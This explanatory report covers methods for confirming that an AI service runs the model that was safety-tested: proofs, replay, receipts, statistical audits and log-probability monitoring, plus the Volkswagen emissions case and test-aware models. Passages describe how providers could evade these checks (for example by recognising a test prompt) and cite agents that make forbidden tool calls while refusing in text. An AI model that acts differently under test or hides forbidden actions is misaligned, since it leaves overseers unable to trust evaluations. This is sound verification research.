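Nearly all of these systems prove the computation of an integer copy of the model, because the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs normally use doesn't always give the same result. Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may change the order depending on how many users' requests it handles together. Most differences are harmless, but some can change which word the model picks, and then every later word may change.

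An integer copy gives the same result every time, but its answers differ from the original's. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same next token first as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's copy of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The loss in ability can be smaller. On a test of general knowledge and another of school mathematics, Sable's copies of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

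If Larch serves the floating-point Tern but makes proofs with an integer copy, it will fail some challenges even if it is honest. At 86.3 percent agreement per token, and assuming independent disagreements, only about 5 percent of 20-token answers would match in full. Solberg therefore requires the provider to serve the integer version. Larch would then need to run its safety tests on that version, for the same reason that it should test its four-bit file.

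A valid proof also doesn't show that the integer copy works well. In early experiments for *Seal, Then Sample*, the conversion kept too few digits in the main stream of values passing through a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the model produced nonsense. A proof of that output could still have been valid. After a repair, the copy's top choice matched the floating-point version's at about 85 percent of positions.

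### Rounding tolerances and sampled blocks

*FlashProve-Next*, which an independent researcher published in November 2026, describes a way to check the floating-point model that the company actually serves. The provider commits to its weights, its settings, and a *rounding contract*, which limits how far each kind of operation may differ from the exact result. While the model answers, the serving software records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation. The provider then commits to this record, after which a hash selects blocks at random, with blocks that require more computation more likely to be chosen. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if it is within the contract's limits.

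Each check starts from recorded values, so small rounding differences don't build up from one block to the next. In tests on five open models, honest calculations passed the check in every one of about 1.85 million blocks. Recording the values slowed a four-billion-parameter model by 1 to 13 percent, depending on the load.

Under the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. The paper states this. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Because a hash picks the samples, a cheater can keep trying offline, and the design allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. The chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, which is just within the target of 2⁻⁴⁰. To catch a provider that cheats on only a tenth of the computation, the system would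 need 691 samples from each of its three pools. The total would rise from 315 samples to 2,073, and proving would take about 6.6 times as much work.

*FlashProve-Next* defends the defaults by arguing that the common ways of saving money affect far more than half of an answer. Larch's June changes to Tern support this. Sending a question to a smaller model makes every block bad, and the paper measured that quantizing all the matrix multiplications makes at least 68 percent of the computation bad. Mixing two models token by token would force a provider to keep both in memory and would save less than half the cost.

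The defense is weaker where safety is concerned. Someone who wants to harm a patient doesn't need to save computation, and changing a few words can turn a warning into a recommendation. The design explicitly does not cover such small changes. It also does not cover an elaborate trick that could save about 70 percent of the work of reading a prompt while making only about 4 percent of the computation look bad. Nobody has measured how this trick would affect the answers.

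It is also far from ready for large commercial models. Proving one reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, took about 570 seconds on an RTX 6000D GPU, roughly 103 times as long as producing the reply. That run used fewer samples than the standard 315. For a four-billion-parameter model, the prototype has completed proofs only with a few samples, which is enough to test the software but not to provide security.

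### Every answer, spot checks and audits after an incident

Proving every answer takes too much computation for an ordinary chat service. Larch would need 40 to 95 times as much GPU time for proofs as for serving, while protected GPUs can attest to every answer with a few percent overhead. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also rules out proofs for real-time conversation, and recommends them for audits and for medical or legal decisions that can wait a few minutes. Proving every such decision is already affordable when there are few of them. At Sable's price, a thousand 4,096-token proofs a month would cost $64, if the model is open and someone serves its integer version.

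Spot checks are practical for more services. The 300 challenges needed to detect a 1 percent substitution rate would cost about $19 with Sable. If Tern were a model like Maverick and requests stayed within 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove 300 answers on one H100 in less than an hour. Even at an overhead of 94 times, proving 300 out of a million answers of similar length would add less than 3 percent to the total GPU time. Proving a fixed 1 percent of all answers, as *FlashProve-Next* suggests, would roughly double the total. The smaller sample is enough if the hospital wants to know whether Larch regularly substitutes models.

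An audit after an incident needs only one proof, and taking an hour to produce it is acceptable. Suppose the patient whose fortieth message asked for more opioids follows Tern's advice and is harmed. The conversation is probably too long for FlashProve, but it may fit within the 16,384 tokens that Sable has handled. A regulator would need only a few proofs, far fewer than the 20,000 that expose the weights, though each would reveal a little about them. If the regulator is allowed to hold the weights, it can rerun the conversation instead, which takes much less computation.

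Larch has to prepare for such an audit before anything goes wrong. It needs a commitment made at the time of the tests, an integer version of the model that actually serves users, and a signed record of each answer with its seed and complete input, including the hidden prompt. Without these, Larch may be unable to prove what happened, even if it is honest. If it can produce a valid proof, that rules out a cheaper model as the source of the advice, and investigators can examine why the tested weights failed in a conversation unlike the tests.

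## What can outsiders check by querying the system?

A regulator that holds Tern's weights can rerun a disputed conversation with far less computation than a proof would take. Most outsiders don't have the weights. An evaluator may have saved some of Tern's answers from the time of the tests, while the hospital may have only the answers it received last month. How much each can learn from new queries depends on what it can compare the results with.

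### Rerunning answers with the weights

In a replay check, the verifier feeds a question and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens. Because the answer already exists, the copy can process all of the answer's tokens at once, which according to *DiFR* is often three to five times as fast as generating them. Anyone with the hardware can run this check on an open model. For Tern, only Larch and the people it trusts with the weights can run it, and everyone else would need a proof or an attestation.

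An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* recounts that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times through the open model Qwen3-235B. The model always picked its top-ranked token instead of sampling at random, yet the runs produced 80 different answers.

The cause is again the order in which GPUs add rounded numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traced what determines that order. Different generations of NVIDIA chips and different versions of the software group additions differently. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. The number of requests a GPU handles together (the batch size) often mattered too, but the content of the other requests never did.

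These differences rarely change a token. *MarginGate* (2026), a paper on repeatable inference, found that tokens change where the model's top two choices are nearly tied. But one changed token early in an answer can change the rest of it.

Hardly any of this variation is random. When Cankaya kept the chip model, software, weights, division of work among GPUs and batch size the same, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except for some quantized models whose software let parallel processes add to the same number in whatever order they finished. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a service built for repeatable answers, reports that 10,000 runs on two H100 machines matched bit for bit. Switching from an H100 to an A100 changed the model's raw scores by about one part in ten million.

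A provider could therefore make exact replay possible by recording a few facts about its setup. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA's rounding on an ordinary processor, and in one test on the attention part of Qwen3-4B, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, the design that most frontier models use.

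### Fixing the seed and scoring what remains

Without such records, a verifier has to tolerate small differences and still notice large ones. *DiFR* does this by removing the largest source of variation, the random choice of each token. Its method relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software gives each possible token *i* a score

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

and picks the token with the highest score. Here ℓ is the model's raw score for the token, *T* is the temperature, and *g* is random noise. The *seed*, a starting number for the random number generator, determines all the noise. If the customer chooses the seed, the verifier can recreate the same noise and should get nearly the same tokens.

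For each token, the verifier records how far the provider's choice falls below its own best choice. If *t* is the provider's token and *t̂* the verifier's, the difference is

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_t$$

Suppose the next word in one of Tern's answers is either "ask" or "call". The verifier computes raw scores of 2.10 for "ask" and 1.95 for "call", and the seed adds noise of 0.30 and 0.50, so "call" scores higher, by 2.45 to 2.40. On Larch's machine, rounding makes the raw scores 2.13 and 1.92, so "ask" scores higher, by 2.43 to 2.42. The verifier records the 0.05 difference between its own two totals, which is small enough for rounding to explain. It then continues from Larch's word, so that one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

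In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Many tokens also match when the provider is dishonest, so the verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set on honest runs. The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. About 300 tokens, a longish answer, were enough to separate models quantized to four bits from the originals almost perfectly. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation in eight bits was harder to detect and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If Larch had promised to serve Tern at full precision, a verifier with the weights could have detected the June quantization in an afternoon.

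The method is weaker when the verifier doesn't know which hardware the provider uses, because the threshold then has to allow for every acceptable setup. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic score could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it still detected the quantization. One honest implementation differed from the others about as much as the eight-bit memory did. Statistics can't determine whether that much variation is acceptable, so the customer has to decide.

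Many providers don't let customers set the seed. A verifier can avoid this problem by requesting answers at temperature zero, which removes the sampling noise, but a dishonest provider could then serve the real model only at temperature zero. The verifier could also ignore the seed and check how probable the tokens are under the real model. *DiFR* adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average score on this check matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance.

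The provider can help by sending compressed copies of the model's internal values with each answer. With these values, two tokens were enough to detect four-bit quantization. However, the values show only that the right model processed the text. A provider could generate the text some other way and then run the model over it, though this would use up the computation it hoped to save.

A replay also needs the complete input. If Larch adds a hidden prompt to the hospital's questions, a verifier without that prompt will see mismatches even though the weights are correct.

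### Making answers repeatable

Providers could remove most of the need for tolerances by using *batch-invariant* kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one gives the same result for a request no matter how many other requests are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published a set in September 2025, and two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon added modes based on the idea.

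Slowdowns have kept these modes out of most commercial services. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns of 34 percent for SGLang and 61.5 percent for the original version. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one customer who wants repeatable answers can slow down everyone in the same batch, cutting total output by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why people use the modes mainly for debugging and verification. In tests for *CoRun* (2026), batch-invariant matrix multiplication took up to 36 times as long as the standard kind.

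These figures describe general-purpose software. DeepSeek wrote custom kernels for its own model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that batch invariance adds negligible overhead when the model generates text. *MarginGate* limits the extra computation by repeating only the steps where the top choices are close. This restored identical answers on Llama-3.1-8B while rechecking about 19 percent of the steps, but the paper covers only models that always pick the top token. A large developer could therefore probably offer repeatable answers with acceptable overhead if it had a reason to.

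Existing deterministic modes also don't always reproduce the same scores. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw scores under different serving conditions. Three of the four deterministic setups tested matched every time with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches in every category of test with Gemma3-4B.

One of those categories matters especially for replay, because a provider generates tokens one at a time, while a verifier saves time by processing the finished text in one pass. On Gemma3-4B, the raw scores from the two procedures matched at no more than half of the 384 positions in any production mode, and at only 3 to 5 in three of them. A verifier who demanded identical scores would therefore accuse an honest provider. Vosti, an inference engine that Qin and colleagues built and formally verified for this purpose, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.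 It generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than the ordinary modes that providers use.

### Keeping a record for later audits

CommitLLM, a protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the software company LambdaClass, falls between a replay and a full proof. The provider serves the model normally, keeps a record of the calculation, and reveals parts of it when someone challenges an answer.

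The project's own description, LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, sets out four steps. First, the verifier uses the public weights to prepare a key containing the root of a Merkle tree and secret random vectors for Freivalds' check on matrix products. The vectors must stay secret because a provider that knew them could construct a wrong product that passes the check. Second, the provider returns each answer with a short receipt that commits the provider to the calculation, the prompt, the settings and the source of randomness. Third, the verifier names some tokens and layers, and the provider opens the matching records. Finally, the verifier checks those records on an ordinary processor.

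Most of the checks are exact. But when the verifier recomputes the attention step, where the model combines information from different parts of the text, it accepts small differences because that step uses floating-point arithmetic. A routine audit checks only a sample of the stored values from earlier in the conversation, while a deep audit checks all of them.

Recording slows generation by 12 to 14 percent, not counting the work of finalizing the commitments, which LambdaClass measures separately and describes as larger. The provider also has to store the records for as long as customers may ask for them. A routine check of one token from Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds. The protocol is for open models, so it would suit a hospital that rents Llama from a host but not one that uses Tern.

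For closed models, an auditor could set up a check before deployment. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trusted auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model and trains a small adapter that makes the model use those words more often when it summarizes its reasoning. The auditor later counts the words in published summaries, which requires no access to the provider's machines. This reliably exposed substitutes of a different family or size. However, it checks only the summary, so Larch could have Tern write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer.

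### Comparing samples of text

Outsiders can also test a service that offers no seeds, receipts or watermarks. They collect answers from it, collect answers to the same prompts from a source they trust, and ask whether both sets could have come from the same model. In statistical terms, let *P* be the distribution of answers from the trusted source and *Q* the distribution from the service. The *null hypothesis* is that

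$$P = Q$$

The auditor computes a number that tends to be larger when *P* and *Q* differ, and raises an alarm if the number exceeds a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the chance of flagging an honest service, and *power* is the chance of flagging a dishonest one.

One such test, known as MET, measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If *k* is the similarity of two answers, such as the number of positions at which their characters match, the test estimates

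$$D(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where *y* and *y*′ come from *P*, and *z* and *z*′ from *Q*. The result is zero when the distributions are the same. Another test, RUT, ranks each of the service's answers among 100 from the reference model by how likely the reference model finds their words. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely.

Both tests run into trouble when a provider substitutes only some of its answers. Suppose a share *q* of them comes from another model with distribution *R*. Then *Q* is a mixture of *P* and *R*, and substituting this into the formula gives

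$$D(P,Q) = q^2\,D(P,R)$$

At a 10 percent substitution rate, the signal is therefore only 1 percent as large as it would be if the provider substituted every answer. A modest number of queries can't distinguish a signal that small from chance.

Cheating is harder to detect because honest providers don't all serve a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures, add penalties for repetition or insert a default system prompt, often without saying so. An auditor who compares them all with a single reference setup will wrongly accuse some of them, and raising the threshold for an accusation to avoid this will mean missing more cheating.

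Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test around this difficulty. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are. For token *t*, let *s* be its surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* the surprisal the model would expect on average, and *σ*² the variance. An answer's score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

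An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. A substitute model tends to leave a few such outliers. The auditor sets the threshold by running this procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate setups and using the most lenient result.

The researchers audited 26 ordinary endpoints (API addresses that serve a particular model) for Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, all of which they classed as honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 for each endpoint. To measure power, the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models into answers they had generated with the claimed model. The table gives the power for 200 requests with a tenth of the answers substituted.

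| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
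| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In 13 of the 16 settings, power was at least 0.69. In the short-answer tests, MET and RUT had no power against 10 percent substitution by the main substitutes. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to them because the researchers adapted both and required them to tolerate the same range of honest setups, but an auditor of real services has to tolerate that range too. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

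The three weak results all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When the developer's own platform served it with long answers, the test almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. This is a serious gap for binding a service to its tests, because replacing one version with a similar one is the most common kind of change. Quantization also goes mostly undetected, since with short answers the audit flagged endpoints with four-bit weights at most 1.3 percent of the time.

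An alarm doesn't prove substitution either. The audit flagged one endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B 79 percent of the time on short answers and 99 percent on long ones, but that endpoint openly adds its own system prompt and may well be serving the correct weights. The alarm would still be useful to a hospital that cares about the whole served system, because the added prompt could change how the model answers patients.

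*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights to score the answers, so outsiders can't use it to audit Tern. MET needs only samples, so an evaluator could save several hundred of Tern's answers during the safety tests and compare them with new answers months later. The reference would then be the evaluated snapshot itself. The comparison could reveal that a very different model had fully replaced Tern, but probably not that a cheaper one was used occasionally.

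### Watching a service for changes

A customer with neither weights nor trusted samples can still compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do this with about the smallest query possible: they send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the *log probabilities* (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns) of the most likely tokens. Log probabilities carry much more information than the token alone, but they vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so the researchers compare averages.

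Suppose a monitor takes *N* samples in each of two periods, and *n* different tokens appear in them. If *ā*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in a period, the test statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

To judge whether *S* is too large to be due to chance, the monitor pools the 2*N* samples, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new groups and recomputes *S*. If the original *S* exceeds nearly all the shuffled values, the two periods probably differ.

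The researchers first tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could detect changes as small as a single step of further training, but it had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which alters the weights much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for MET.

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, though many endpoints were in the study for only part of that time and the average was a little under three months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per monitored endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly smaller. Open models accounted for 34 of the 37, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none.

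The rule for these live services was much stricter than the laboratory test. It compared one day's samples with the next day's and required *S* to be above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The count therefore probably leaves out many small changes, and a provider that altered its model gradually over several weeks could have stayed below the threshold.

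Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some changes may have been harmless. On one endpoint at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text. New hardware can also trigger an alarm.

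The method also misses changes that don't affect the first token after "x". That token would probably stay the same if a provider added a safety filter for drug questions or a router that sends only long requests to another model. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch. If a provider misrouted 0.8 percent of requests, as Anthropic did in early August 2025, a day's 24 samples would have about an 18 percent chance of including at least one misrouted request, and a single odd sample would barely change the average.

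Providers can easily interfere with these checks. Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring customers who reached its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter to request at least 16 tokens, which makes each check more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test prompt, the letter "x", and keep returning the old log probabilities.

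A stable record can show only that the model hasn't changed since the hospital's first query. If Larch replaced Tern between the safety tests and that query, the hospital's monitor would show no change for years while tracking the wrong model. Larch or its evaluator could fix this by publishing Tern's log probabilities for a set of prompts at the time of the tests, which would give the hospital a baseline from the evaluated snapshot. The evaluator could hold back some of the prompts so that Larch couldn't prepare answers for all of them.

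## Can the same weights behave differently after testing?

Suppose Larch publishes Tern's log probabilities at the time of the tests, and the hospital's monitor records matching values every day for a year. The hospital then has good evidence that it receives the model Larch tested. It still can't conclude that Tern refuses 96 percent of dangerous requests from the hospital's patients, because that rate depends on what the patients write.

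Apart from rounding, a committed model is a fixed function of its input and random seed, but the mix of inputs can change after release. Let *P* be the distribution of inputs in the tests and *Q* the distribution in use, where an input is everything the model has in front of it. Let ℓ(*x*), a number between 0 and 1, be the loss on input *x*. Here it is the probability that Tern gives dangerous advice. The failure rates in testing and in use are the averages

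$$R_P=\sum_x P(x)\,\ell(x),\qquad R_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The two failure rates differ by at most this distance. Their difference is the sum of (*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) ℓ(*x*) over all inputs *x*, which is largest when the loss is 1 on every input that is more common in use than in testing and 0 on all others. The difference then equals the distance, so no tighter limit holds for every model.

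Larch tested Tern on single questions in English. Suppose the hospital's traffic is more varied:

| Kind of input | Share in tests | Share in use | Tern's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question in English | 100% | 60% | 4% |
| Single question in Portuguese | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Long conversation | 0% | 25% | 20% |

The distance is half of 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.25, or 0.40. Tern fails 4 percent of the time in the tests and 8.6 percent of the time in the hospital, more than twice as often. Larch never measured the last two failure rates. If both were zero, the overall rate in use would be 2.4 percent, and if both were 100 percent, it would be 42.4 percent. Larch's test result is compatible with either. (All of this assumes that the patients' English questions resemble the testers'.)

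### Prompts, tools and memory

The hospital can unintentionally raise the distance to its maximum of 1 by adding its own system prompt. Every input in use then contains text that no test input had, so the two distributions don't overlap and the bound allows any failure rate. Larch's result may still apply to the hospital's use if Tern behaves similarly under both prompts, but someone has to measure whether it does.

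In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how much the system prompt affects a model's tool use. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and asked for data the models should not have accessed. Each request ran under three system prompts. One described only the job, another also told the model to check that an action was authorized, and the third told it to call the relevant tools before responding. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied across the prompts by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and by 57 for the most affected.

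The size of that range partly reflects the scoring, which treated any call to a data tool as forbidden in four of the six fields. A prompt that urged the model to call tools was therefore bound to score badly in those fields. But operators do write such prompts, because they want their assistants to be helpful.

The same experiment casts doubt on tests that look only at text. Even under the cautious prompt, models refused in their final reply after attempting the forbidden call in 219 runs, and all six models did this at least once. Cartagena and Teixeira also describe an earlier study of a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. The agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people had reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Larch's 96 percent counts refusals in text. If the hospital lets Tern look up records or send prescriptions to a pharmacy, that figure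 is little help in predicting which records Tern will open.

Stored memory can change the input more gradually. Qiu distinguishes the information a system could draw on from the part that reaches the model, and describes how facts get lost in between, for instance when a summary distorts or omits them. Suppose the hospital's software condenses each patient's history into a few lines, and after a month the summary no longer mentions a past overdose. Tern might then answer the same question about opioids quite differently, even though its weights haven't changed. A model's earlier decisions also become part of its later inputs, so one bad answer can influence the ones that follow. Qiu's position paper includes no experiments, so it gives reasons to expect such effects but doesn't measure their size.

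### Volkswagen's certified cars

In these examples, nobody intended the model to behave differently in use. But for about seven years, Volkswagen sold cars in the United States with software deliberately designed to behave differently on the road than in the official test.

US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on a dynamometer (a set of rollers) following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the US just as the limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful pollutant, became much stricter. In its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, the company admitted that supervisors had realized they could not design a diesel engine that met the new limits and also attracted enough customers. From 2006, engineers developed software that recognized the published speed schedules, ran the car in a mode that met the limits during a test, and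 weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Some engineers objected, and at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger engine. Outside of tests, that engine used less of the urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust, so the car could have a smaller tank for the solution and a bigger trunk.

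In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the cars with the smaller engine. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode during ordinary driving, which strained the exhaust system. They improved the software's ability to detect tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new code during maintenance on cars that customers already owned, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

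The first public evidence came from Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), who drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nongovernmental organization, commissioned the work. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. On the laboratory test, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer, well under the limit of about 0.043.

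Ordinary differences between road and laboratory conditions could not easily explain such a gap. The third car met the limit on every route except a hilly one, and the road tests started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions compared with the laboratory test. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

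The study did not reveal the cause, which took more than another year to find. California's regulators and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and the company offered false explanations and supposed fixes. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

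The first notice covered roughly 482,000 cars. Adding cars with the larger engines brought the total to about 590,000, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Cars with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with the larger one up to nine times. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

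Artifact binding would not have helped against the original scheme, because the cars on sale ran the same kind of software that had let the test cars pass.

### From the laboratory to the road

The regulators responded by making their tests less predictable and more like ordinary driving. A week after the first notice, Bunker (2015) told carmakers in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* to expect additional tests under conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter in normal use. *EPA to test other diesels* reported that an EPA official said the agency would not tell carmakers what those tests were.

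In the European Union, new car models have had to pass a test on the road since September 2017. The European Commission began developing the test in 2007, but according to the European Court of Auditors, the scandal sped up many of the legal changes, including mandatory checks on cars already in use. Since 2019, approval authorities have had to carry out these checks every year, and independent parties can run officially recognized tests through accredited laboratories, according to *Clean Mobility*, a set of questions and answers from the Commission.

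The new tests seem to have worked. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) covers 117 cars the centre had tested on the road since 2015. Most of the diesels approved under the old rules exceeded their laboratory limits of 80 or 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometer, some by several grams. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the on-road limits.

The centre is part of the Commission, which wrote the rules. The on-road limits are also looser than the laboratory ones. At first they were 2.1 times as high, but that is still only 168 milligrams for a new diesel, so the looser limits can't account for most of the improvement.

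An AI model could learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone writing a detector into it. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both reported in late 2026 that frontier models often suspect they are being tested, and Anthropic says this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may still act as it would otherwise, but a developer that observes it only in tests can't tell whether it does. The developer also can't search the weights for a switch the way an engineer could search a car's software.

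### Fix the model, then draw the questions

A realistic test can also mislead if the provider knows the questions in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the USENIX Security conference, examines audits in which a provider commits to a model and then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model meets a standard on the auditor's data. If the provider sees the data before it commits, it can prepare a model that scores over 99 percent on the audit but under 30 percent on fresh samples from the same source, which is worse than chance for yes-or-no predictions. The proof is valid and the commitment holds, but they concern only the audit data.

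The main experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of thresholds, on public datasets on topics such as credit and employment. The evidence for neural networks is preliminary. Of nine published certification schemes, the researchers judged six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the scheme's description allowed audits on public datasets. Auditors can't reliably detect forged training data by comparing it with the audit data, because it regularly passed standard statistical tests.

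Luck and colleagues attribute the weakness to the older schemes proving only that a model *h* passes a check *f* on one dataset *S*. The auditor wants to know whether *h* has a property *F* across the whole population that *S* came from. Their definition of a secure certification therefore requires, in addition to the usual requirements for commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, that the audit reject a committed model lacking *F* with high probability, however the provider cheats. This requirement uses a slightly relaxed version of *F*, because an auditor with a finite sample can't detect a model that falls just short.

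Their remedy, *commit-sample-prove*, reorders the steps so that the provider commits to the model before the auditor draws the test data at random. The provider then proves how the committed model performs on that data.

The order matters because of how sampling works. Let *R* be Tern's true failure rate on some population of questions and *R̂* its failure rate on *n* questions drawn independently from that population. If the weights are already fixed, each question is an independent trial with average loss *R*, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample:

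$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To estimate the rate within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence, set ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05, and solve for *n*:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2}\approx 18{,}444.4$$

So 18,445 fresh questions are enough. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size, its training data or Larch's honesty. But if Larch could choose the weights after seeing the questions, the inequality would no longer apply, because the losses would depend on that choice. Tern could then score perfectly on all 18,445 questions and fail on every other question.

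Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so a real test can often be smaller. For a failure rate near 4 percent, the usual approximation gives about 1,500 questions for the same precision. To report a rate for each of the five drug categories as precisely, Larch would need that many questions in each category.

The same reasoning applies when a developer trains twenty variants and picks the best. Suppose Larch commits to all twenty before the evaluator tests each on the same fresh questions. Dividing the 5 percent chance of error among the twenty variants raises the required number of questions to 33,424. All twenty estimates are then within one percentage point of the truth with 95 percent confidence, including the estimate for whichever variant Larch picks.

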